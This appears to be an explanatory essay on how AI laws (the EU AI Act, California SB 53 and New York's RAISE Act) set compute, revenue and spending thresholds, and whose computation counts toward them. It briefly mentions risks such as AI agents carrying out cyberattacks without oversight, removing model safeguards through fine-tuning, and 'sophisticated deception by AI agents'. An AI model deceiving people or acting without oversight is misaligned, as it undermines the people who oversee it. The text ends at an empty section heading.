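# Who Counts as One AI Actor Under Compute and Capability Thresholds in Law

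## What a legal threshold counts

A threshold in AI law is a value that some quantity must pass before certain duties apply. The quantity may be the computation used to make a model, the yearly revenue of the company that built it, the number of people who use it, or a score on a test. A developer above the threshold may have to assess dangers, publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while one below it has fewer duties or none. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, works this way for the most advanced models, and so does California's Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53. Applying either law requires first deciding what to measure and whom to attribute it to. The number for a single model differs from the number for the company that trained it, and differs again when the company's owners and sister firms are included.

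### Compute, FLOP and agents

AI laws have relied most on training compute. A large AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs example data through the function and adjusts the parameters to improve the output. This process consists of arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part. Each arithmetic operation is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and training compute is the total number of these operations. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares that total to the distance a car has travelled. Training compute is different from a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a month or with few chips in a year.

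According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), total compute is typically proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so a developer who doubles both uses about four times the compute. The Commission, the EU's executive, considers this an advantage because a single threshold can account for both size and data.

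The numbers are so large that laws write them as powers of ten. The number 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros, and 10^26 is ten times as much. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1×10^25 FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 about 4.6×10^26. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, took roughly 5×10^26. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Many such figures are inferences. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's test scores. For models whose compute it knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 6×10^25 FLOP could be on either side of a 10^26 threshold.

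What belongs in the total is also unsettled. Developers first pre-train a model on broad data, then fine-tune it on narrower data, and often add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. They also run many experiments that never become part of a product. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, but the EU and California laws both cover more, in different words. The choice matters a great deal because Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a small fraction of AI companies' spending on computing for research and development. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models, the median estimate of that fraction is about 12 percent.

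After training, a model still needs computation every time it produces an answer, a process called inference. A single answer takes very little computation next to a training run, but a popular model's answers can together exceed its training compute many times over. An AI agent is a model set up to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the result and tries again. A company can run thousands of copies of one model as agents at the same time, even if it only rents access from the company that trained the model. This work is inference, so a count of training compute ordinarily leaves it out. It is also growing fast. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in capacity for running agents at 4.6 times in the year to late 2026, against 2.6 times for computing capacity.

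### Why laws draw lines at all

Laws used thresholds long before AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. American wage law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue from certain record-keeping duties, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks with $250 billion or more in assets more closely. Thresholds help keep duties proportionate, since a duty that a large company hardly notices can put a small one out of business. They also help regulators with limited staff decide where to look first. But they are somewhat crude, because most risks rise gradually while the added scrutiny begins all at once.

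In AI law, compute stands in for capability. This is based on what researchers call scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction errors fall fairly smoothly as developers add compute, along with data and parameters. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, though for many tasks a nearly right answer is useless anyway.

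The better argument for compute is that a developer can estimate it before training starts. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and effects on society appear only after release. Bommasani and colleagues observe that it is hard to demand good training-data practices from a developer who learns only after deployment that the law applied. Compute also leaves traces that outsiders, such as the operators of computing facilities, may be able to check.

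Training compute is a weak measure of danger, and it gets weaker as algorithms improve. Research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* found that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget about every nine months. If that pace held for three years, a developer could do with roughly 6×10^24 FLOP what had once taken 10^26. Small specialised models can also be dangerous. When researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to find toxic molecules, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. The European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but keeps it as the most suitable approach at present. Bommasani and colleagues would use it, if at all, as an easily applied first filter, and that seems to be the most it is suited for.

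### The five parts of a threshold

Writing a legal threshold involves five choices: the quantity, the line, the unit, the aggregation rule and the period. SB 53 makes all five in its definition of a "large frontier developer", the category that bears the act's heavier duties. A frontier developer is someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. The quantity is revenue, the line is $500 million, and the period is the preceding calendar year. The unit, meaning what the test applies to, is the developer. The aggregation rule determines whose revenue is counted, and here it includes the revenue of affiliates, which are companies tied to the developer by control.

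Each choice can change the result on its own. For example, if the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, a line set at the size of today's largest run will be a fifth of the size of the largest run a year from now, and many more models will be above it. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 (10 and 80 in alternative scenarios) and more than 200 by 2030.

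Those projections depend on the unit being counted. Epoch AI counts a model only when it involves a new training run of its own. It therefore counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model, because their Chinese developer made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator who counted every released variant would get a higher figure for the same amount of training. A law can also apply its test to a computing cluster, a group of linked chips in a data centre, rather than to a model or a company.

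The aggregation rule matters whenever the quantity being counted is split among several entities. Without such a rule, a developer near a revenue threshold could stay below it by booking some of its sales through a sister company. But if the rule is very broad, a small laboratory could cross the threshold because a distant owner has sales in another industry.

Thresholds also differ in the period they cover. Revenue is counted anew each year, whereas compute adds up over the life of a model. Under California's definition, a frontier developer whose revenue first passes $500 million during 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in January 2027. That delay matters because AI companies can multiply their sales within a year.

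### Who has the duty, and whose numbers count

People discussing these laws tend to conflate three questions: who bears the duty, what the law measures, and whose quantities it adds up. The answers can be three different things.

In the EU, the duty falls on the provider, the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, but the compute threshold applies to each model separately. A provider with ten unrelated models of 2×10^24 FLOP each has used 2×10^25 FLOP in total, yet none of its models exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10^25. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the provider of a model above the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks and may then argue that the model lacks the capabilities that the law presumes. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic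 risk.

Under California's revenue test, a company's revenue can count towards the threshold without the company having any duties under the act. Suppose a frontier developer has an affiliate that sells furniture and has never trained a model. The affiliate's revenue counts towards the $500 million and may push the developer over that threshold, but the affiliate does not acquire any duties as a result.

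The company with a legal duty and the company whose activity is measured may not even share an owner. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, directed officials to write rules for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that these companies would have had to report on foreign customers whose training runs were large enough to produce large models. Such arrangements will keep coming up because the owners and users of AI chips are often different companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) added separate estimates of how much compute the leading developers use.

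### Two companies and one model

Most of these difficulties arise in a hypothetical case where company A trains a model and company B then trains it further.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8×10^25 FLOP, for the original model | 3×10^25 FLOP, for further training of A's model |
| Yearly revenue | $300 million | $250 million |
| Yearly spending on AI research | $600 million | $500 million |
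| Ownership | 55% one owner, 45% an investor | 100% the owner that holds 55% of A |

The investor has $60 billion in revenue. A and B together have 40 staff. They also run several thousand AI agents on a model they rent from company D.

A capability threshold depends on what an AI can do rather than what went into making it, but it still has to specify whose ability counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI by capability, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, while granting that compute, revenue and spending are often easier to administer and easier for companies to predict. The catastrophic risks in SB 53 include a model that gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon and a model that carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. The model carries out the cyberattack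 alone, so a tester can look for that ability in the model. Making the weapon also takes a person, so the tester would have to compare what people manage with and without the model. A whole firm may be able to do still more. The 40 people at A and B and their agents might together finish a project that neither group could finish alone. The ability can also change while the model stays exactly the same, and Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer who alters how several copies of a model work together inside a product. They use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole organisation by one component examined in isolation, because risk arises from software, hardware and management in combination. A tester who examined only the model that company D rents out would miss whatever A and B gain by running thousands of copies of it under the direction of 40 people.

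## The model as the unit

The EU and California both apply their compute thresholds to a model, so both need rules about which computation counts toward which model. In the example of companies A and B, A used 8×10^25 FLOP to train its model, and B used another 3×10^25 to train it further. This could count as one model of 1.1×10^26 FLOP or two models with separate totals, and either company could be responsible for the result. The EU's rules on these questions are fairly detailed, while California's are shorter and unclear about a company in B's position.

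### The European presumption

The EU uses two compute thresholds for models. The lower one, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally qualifies if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because it is the typical amount of compute used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. The threshold is only an indication. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose.

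The higher threshold, 10^25 FLOP, is in the AI Act itself. The act presumes that a model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Such a model is classed as having systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Because the definition refers to the most advanced models, the capability it requires rises as the field advances, but the compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission amends it.

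A provider that contests the presumption must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast test results. The European Commission will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept the argument that safeguards have made a model safe, since in its view a model that needs safeguards still poses the risk. The provider's duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition and end only if the Commission accepts the provider's case.

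Providers may have to notify the Commission before a model exists. The Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts, and an estimate above 10^25 floating-point operations starts the two-week notification deadline. A study for the Commission's research centre (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025, in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*) proposes the same moment, when a developer commits resources to pre-training. It adds that the law should clarify how certain a developer must be of passing the threshold.

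It is unclear whether the guidelines changed in 2026. Mayer Brown's client note *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives 2026 dates for them, but the publication page of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives 18 July 2025 and lists no revised version, and the 10^23 figure in Mayer Brown's note is the same as before. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and enforcement has begun. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Its AI Office, which supervises the providers, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's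 first requests for information*.

The Commission must adjust the 10^25 threshold when technical progress requires it, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. It also reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months.

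### One model from pre-training onwards

Developers usually keep changing a model after its first training run, by fine-tuning it, compressing it, merging its parameters with those of another model or releasing new versions. The European Commission acknowledges that this makes it hard to say where one model ends and another begins, so it defines a model broadly. Under its definition, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run. Everything the provider does to the model afterwards, or has someone else do on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, before and after release.

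The total can therefore pass the threshold long after a model goes on sale. Suppose a provider pre-trains a model with 7×10^24 FLOP, releases it, and the next year uses another 4×10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1×10^25 FLOP, and the provider must notify the Commission. Renaming the later version would not restart the count. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft guidelines with the final ones, stresses that later development by the original provider never creates a new model. For this reason, the Commission asks providers who start below the threshold to monitor compute throughout the model's life.

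The same approach determines who is responsible. A company that commissions a model and markets it as its own is the provider, even if a contractor ran all the chips. A website that hosts a model for download does not become its provider. When a consortium has a model developed, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, and the Commission would decide case by case. That leaves some doubt about who the provider is when training is spread over many owners.

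A company can become the provider of a model it had no part in developing if the developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a product it sells there. A model kept in-house also counts as being on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. In all these cases, the compute total belongs to the model, and the duty falls on whoever supplies the model in the EU, whether or not that company paid for the computation.

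### When a modifier becomes a provider

Different rules apply when someone other than the original provider, and not acting for it, modifies a model. Under the AI Act, a modified model may be a new model, but the Act does not specify when the modifier becomes its provider. The European Commission considers this downstream modifier a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

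The threshold is a fraction because the same modification costs more on a larger model. For a common type of large language model, the Commission approximates training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of text on which the developer trains the model. Training the same model on D′ further tokens takes about 6 × P × D′. Dividing the second amount by the first leaves D′/D, so the size of the model drops out. Using a third of the original compute means training on about a third as much data again, whether the model is large or small.

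If a modifier does not know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3×10^24 FLOP for an original model with systemic risk (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3×10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model (a third of 10^23).

Company B used 3×10^25 FLOP to modify a model that Company A had trained with 8×10^25 FLOP. That is 37.5 percent of the original compute, which is above the one-third threshold, so B becomes the provider of the modified model if it is independent of A. Because A's original is above 10^25 FLOP, the modified model also counts as having systemic risk, and B must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties. B's technical documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the modification.

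If B acts on A's behalf, B is not a provider. The extra training belongs to A's model, which now has a total of 1.1×10^26 FLOP, and A remains responsible for all of it. The hardware, the data and the finished model could be identical in both cases. A and B share a majority owner, but that alone does not establish whether B acts for A, which is the question under the guidelines. The Commission says that control of the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor. This matters when a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service and never holds a copy.

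B's result is also uncertain, because its 37.5 percent share depends on A's compute estimate, and the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. If A's model had actually taken 10^26 FLOP, 25 percent more than A estimated, B's share would be 30 percent and B would be below the line.

The fallback values can matter even more. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to modify A's model. This is equal to 12.5 percent of the original compute, well under the one-third limit. But if A has not disclosed its compute and the company cannot estimate it, the limit falls to 3.3×10^24 FLOP. The company would then be at about three times the limit and have the duties of a provider.

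### Four modifiers at 30 percent

The one-third rule has a more basic weakness when several companies modify a model in turn. Suppose the original took 6×10^24 FLOP to train, below the threshold for systemic risk, and four unconnected companies each add 30 percent of that amount.

| Company | Compute added | Total afterwards | Share of the original | Share of the version received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
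| First | 1.8×10^24 | 7.8×10^24 | 30% | 30% |
| Second | 1.8×10^24 | 9.6×10^24 | 30% | 23% |
| Third | 1.8×10^24 | 1.14×10^25 | 30% | 19% |
| Fourth | 1.8×10^24 | 1.32×10^25 | 30% | 16% |

No company adds more than a third of the original model's compute, whether "the original model" means the first version or the one that the company received. Together, though, the four add 120 percent to the first version's compute. Under the guidelines, a model's total includes the compute used to produce any existing weights it builds on, so the third company's version is above 10^25 FLOP. But the original provider's model took only 6×10^24 FLOP to train, and none of the four companies meets the criterion for becoming a provider. A single company that did the same work would clearly meet it.

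One third is only an indicative criterion. The test is significant change, so the Commission could treat the third or fourth company as a provider if its modification made the model much more capable. It could also designate the model as having systemic risk. If the companies were working to a common plan, it could ask whether they were acting for one another or as a consortium. These powers make deliberate splitting risky. They deal less well with gradual change, because the test applies to each company's modification separately, and four modest modifications could add up to a very different model. The companies would also lose the main benefit of a numerical rule, which is being able to work out their duties in advance.

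Compute thresholds can also miss modifications that use very little compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that fine-tuning typically needs less than 1 percent of the compute used for pre-training, and a small amount of fine-tuning can be enough to remove a model's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) raises this objection to compute thresholds for modifiers, and adds that such thresholds are somewhat arbitrary and that developers can stop just below them. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently exceed the one-third threshold, but it describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and expects more modifiers to become providers as they use more compute.

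*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports an alternative test, proposed by Hacker and Holweg, that sorts modifications by kind. Minor fine-tuning, standing instructions to the model and a connection to a searchable document store would be insubstantial, while extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and the removal of safeguards would be substantial. This test would catch some dangerous changes that take little compute, but it would still need a line between minor and extensive fine-tuning. Another study for the Commission, *A framework to categorise modified general-purpose AI models as new models*, discusses comparing the model's behaviour before and after the change, either across its range of capabilities or answer by answer. This comes closest to what the Commission wants to know, but it requires a finished modification and access to both versions, whereas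 a company can estimate its compute beforehand.

### California and New York

California's threshold is ten times higher. SB 53, whose definitions Counsel Stack reproduces, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A developer who trains a model with 9×10^25 operations and then adds 2×10^25 of reinforcement learning therefore has a frontier model. So far, this way of counting matches the European lifecycle rule.

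The wording is harder to apply when the preceding model came from someone else. B used 3×10^25 operations itself. If A's 8×10^25 also count, the total is 1.1×10^26 and the modified model is above the threshold. The argument for counting A's operations is that the definition includes the original training run and does not limit "a preceding foundation model" to the developer's own models. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to a model for which "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold, and B has used less than a third of that amount.

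Both points may be right. The modified model would then be a frontier model without a frontier developer, since A used 8×10^25 operations, B used 3×10^25, and neither reached 10^26 alone. If A had done all the training itself, it would have been a frontier developer. The act adds up the revenue of affiliated companies, but its definitions have no such rule for compute and no equivalent of the EU rule on work done on a provider's behalf. One could argue that A "uses" the computing power of a contractor it hires, which would cover B's compute if A had commissioned B's work.

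California has no one-third rule or other minimum for modifications. If every modifier inherited the whole original run, anyone who briefly fine-tuned a model of 2×10^26 operations would have trained a frontier model, even a university group with a few rented chips. The legislature probably did not intend this, and "the person has used" more naturally refers to the person's own computing. On that reading B is not a frontier developer, but the text also permits the other reading.

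New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and now uses nearly the same definitions. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same 10^26 threshold and the same sentence on later modifications, and it also includes developers who have only begun training. The bill became law on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

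New York defines "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert", while California's list of definitions omits the word. If A and B planned the two stages of training together, New York could treat them as a single person who had used 1.1×10^26 operations. If B downloaded A's model and trained it without any arrangement between them, the definition would not apply to them.

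New York's earlier text differed more, combining the compute threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also covered distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that a student model counted as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from another frontier model. The amended definitions have no such provision, so a student model now counts only if it passes 10^26 operations, like any other model.

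### What goes into the total

All of these calculations assume that a developer knows what to add up. Besides the formula based on parameters and tokens, the European Commission allows an estimate from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the share of that speed the chips reach. The Commission gives the example of an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 3×10^14 FLOP per second and 50 percent use, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP.

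The formula gives the amount of compute used for a given piece of work, but the provider has to decide which work to include. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly changes the model's parameters. To determine whether a model has systemic risk, a provider must generally count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

This broader total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material produced by another model or by an earlier version of the same one. Discarded samples count too, so if a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 goes into the total, because the developer had to generate them all to find the best 10. When a developer merges the weights of several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights also counts.

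Providers may leave out publicly accessible synthetic data, tests that do not improve the model, and auxiliary models such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning. They may also leave out research that helps only through what people learn from it, and the training of a teacher model used in distillation.

This last exclusion can make a large difference. Suppose training a teacher model took 3×10^26 FLOP. Its developer uses 10^24 FLOP to generate private training data with it and 4×10^24 to train a student on that data. The student's total is 5×10^24, half the threshold, although much of its capability comes from a teacher that took sixty times as much compute. If the developer had copied the teacher's weights instead of its outputs, the full 3×10^26 would have counted. The Commission excludes the teacher's training compute even where teacher and student count as the same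 model, as they may under the lifecycle rule when one provider makes both.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue against this kind of narrow counting, though not in relation to any particular law. Their first principle is that a developer should count all of a project's technical costs and compute, including teacher models, discarded versions and operations that were not strictly necessary. Otherwise, they argue, developers will move work into exempt activities. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, from which V3 had gained some of its abilities by distillation. The two models are also difficult to separate because R1 is itself a further-trained V3.

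Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society and open resources that a developer gets free from others. The second exemption would lower some totals that the Commission's rules raise.

| Computation | In the Commission's broader total? | In the total of Casper and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Yes |
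| Training existing weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes | Yes, unless they were free and open |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No | Yes, unless it was free and open |
| Training several versions and keeping the best | Not listed | Yes, all of them |
| Testing a model only for dangerous behaviour | No | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |

B's total would depend on how it got A's model. If A had released the model openly and B had downloaded it, B would count only its own 3×10^25 FLOP. If B had bought access or worked with A under a contract, B would count A's run as well, because Casper and colleagues treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. They would also count a resource that the same developer had openly released shortly before, for example within six months. Otherwise, a developer could publish a half-finished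 model, download it and restart its compute count at zero.

Casper and colleagues' case against excluding teacher models is strong where a single company trains both teacher and student, since that company has the records and chose the method. It is weaker where the teacher belongs to someone else. A developer who pays for answers from a rival's model often cannot know how much compute was used to train it, so Casper and colleagues accept estimates. A full count also requires a way to divide shared work. If one teacher serves ten students, adding its whole training run to each would count the same computation ten times. They acknowledge that research within a company never separates neatly into projects, and propose that developers file itemised reports explaining what they included and why.

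They also recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which could trigger the rules. A developer could keep one of the two figures low by changing its mix of human-written data, which is expensive but takes no compute to produce, and machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. California's definition leaves similar questions open. It names fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications, but not synthetic data, discarded samples or teacher models.

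### Computation after training

Even a complete count of training compute would miss the computation a model uses after training. A developer can let a model reason longer before it answers, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Either can improve results without changing the weights. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that the EU threshold and the 2023 American reporting threshold both leave out this computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also warns that it can greatly alter a model's risks without changing the training total.

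The EU's broader total does include some of this work. Computation that a model uses to generate private synthetic data counts, even though the model is running and not training, because the data goes into training a model. The same amount of computation used on a customer's problem does not count. The thousands of agents that A and B run on company D's model therefore add nothing to any model's total when they write code or analyse results, but any computation they use to produce private training data for B's model does count.

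*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) concludes that any measure of performance should include inference compute, since developers can trade it against training compute. It cites a reported 1:4 ratio of training to inference compute and predicts that the share of inference will grow. A legal total that includes inference would be hard to design, however. A simple sum would rise with a model's popularity, and a million easy questions could outweigh one long attempt at a dangerous task. Compute per task would be more informative, but the customer often chooses it after the developer has released the model.

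Defenders of training thresholds reply that the thresholds were only meant as a first filter. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats them as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and points out that compute is one of several ways in which the AI Act identifies systemic risk. Ansari also considers the thresholds useful for screening, though insufficient once a model is in use. This is a good defence where a second check exists. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk if it performs like the most advanced models when given enough time to reason. Under California's definition, by contrast, a model trained with 9×10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however much computation its users give it afterwards.

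## The developer as the unit

Rules about models depend on where one model ends and the next begins, and on which computation belongs to each. A law can avoid many of these questions by applying its threshold to the company that builds the models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They propose an entity-based trigger, a threshold on a property of the organisation, such as its yearly spending on AI research. The proposal concerns only the most advanced general-purpose systems. By their count, five to ten American firms produce such systems. Rules about particular models and uses would remain, in a smaller role.

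The argument for treating the developer as the unit has three premises: a model's properties are poor proxies for danger and soon become outdated, risk arises from everything a developer does, and companies change more slowly than models.

### Proxies that wear out

Ball and Ramakrishnan object to training compute as a proxy, though not to proxies in general, since the law uses them all the time. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Its supporters expected that threshold to cover the generation of models after GPT-4. In September 2024, however, OpenAI also released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although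 it was almost certainly below the threshold. Within months another small model, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

They also expect the counting to get harder. When a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, the developer has to know whether the repeated work counts twice. If future models keep learning after release, all the computation used to run them might count as training. The European Commission has answered many of these questions, but each American state could answer them differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

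A law could instead refer directly to dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan would be cautious about this because researchers still disagree about how to measure such properties, and because the properties may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect. Such a trigger would also give developers a reason not to test for these properties, since finding one would bring them under the law. Outside testing would reduce this problem, but for now the public depends on developers for most of what it knows about their models.

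The premise works well as a criticism of compute thresholds but less well as an argument for spending thresholds, because spending is also a proxy. A company's budget shows that it is trying to build the most advanced systems, but not whether it has succeeded or whether the result is dangerous.

### Risks that no single model carries

Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than the properties of any model. A developer may guard an algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign state steals it and uses it to train powerful models. It may fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe risks from combinations of models. Suppose a developer's best model is a capable agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge, while a weaker model at the same company has that knowledge. Together, the two could pose a serious risk that neither poses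 alone. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also be as dangerous as one large model, even if each is far below a compute threshold.

Some supporters of regulating AI at the level of the developer compare developers to banks. American regulators approve medicines one product at a time, since a medicine that has left the factory does not usually become riskier through what the manufacturer does later. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. An AI system with hundreds of millions of users is more like the bank's product, because its developer has to keep defending it against new kinds of attack.

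This premise is the strongest of the three, but it mainly supports company-wide duties, which a law can impose while still using a model as the trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such mixed designs themselves and consider them a possible intermediate step. For example, a law could apply to every developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 FLOP, or with $100 million worth of compute, and then regulate all of that developer's risky activities. Another design would cover only developers that have trained a model of that size and also spend at least a certain amount each year. Mixed designs keep some of the weaknesses of a model trigger, because a developer with many small models, none above the threshold, would escape the law however dangerous their combined use was.

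Company-wide duties also avoid the need to define what counts as a new model. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in the systems it is training, storing or running. It would also report important decisions made between those dates, whether it called them a new release, an update or a change to a product. This settles the boundary problem within one company, but not when company B further trains company A's model. In that case, the question is no longer whose model it is, but whether A and B are one developer.

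### A line on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statutory wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as a person or entity that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data. Its stated or foreseeable aim must be a model that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks and reason at least about as well as a typical person. The $1 billion figure is illustrative, and legislators could choose another, count only spending on compute, or combine the two measures.

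Because planned spending counts, the law would cover a newcomer with a large budget before it had trained anything. Because only spending on AI research counts, it would not cover a supermarket chain with huge sales that was just trying out AI. But the definition depends on the purpose of the work, so someone has to decide which salaries, chips and experiments belong to covered research. A company near the threshold would have an incentive to classify its costs favourably, just as it does with computation.

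Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this kind of trigger to need fewer updates, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than their models and legislators without technical training can follow those changes more easily. They are probably right that the leading companies change slowly, but budgets are less stable. The compute used for leading models has grown about fivefold a year. If budgets keep rising, a fixed spending threshold will cover more developers each year, just as a fixed compute threshold covers more models.

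The exact spending threshold matters little as long as the leading developers spend far more than everyone else, because any threshold between the two groups covers the same companies. Once other developers' spending starts to fill that gap, legislators will have to revise a spending threshold as well.

### Danger below the line

Ball and Ramakrishnan think existing legal doctrines could deal with companies that split their spending among subsidiaries. They worry more that dangerous capabilities may spread to developers well behind the leaders, so that a model from a company far below the spending threshold could help someone make a biological weapon.

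If better algorithms keep doubling the effect of a given compute budget every nine months, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $63 million in three years, even if chips became no cheaper. The total cost of catching up might fall more slowly, because it also includes salaries and failed experiments. Still, within a few years a $1 billion threshold could exempt companies able to build what only covered developers can build now.

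Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the leading developers would need their own rules even in that world, because some risks, such as sophisticated deception by AI agents, would still be specific to the most advanced systems. That is a good reason to keep an entity-based trigger, but it does not help with developers below the trigger, and they admit they have no very good answer for those. If only a few firms behind the leaders could build a certain kind of dangerous system, a second entity-based regime might cover them, though Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt the number would stay small for long. Strict limits on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international coordination. They support, without much reservation, heavy investment in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

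### Revenue tiers in California and New York

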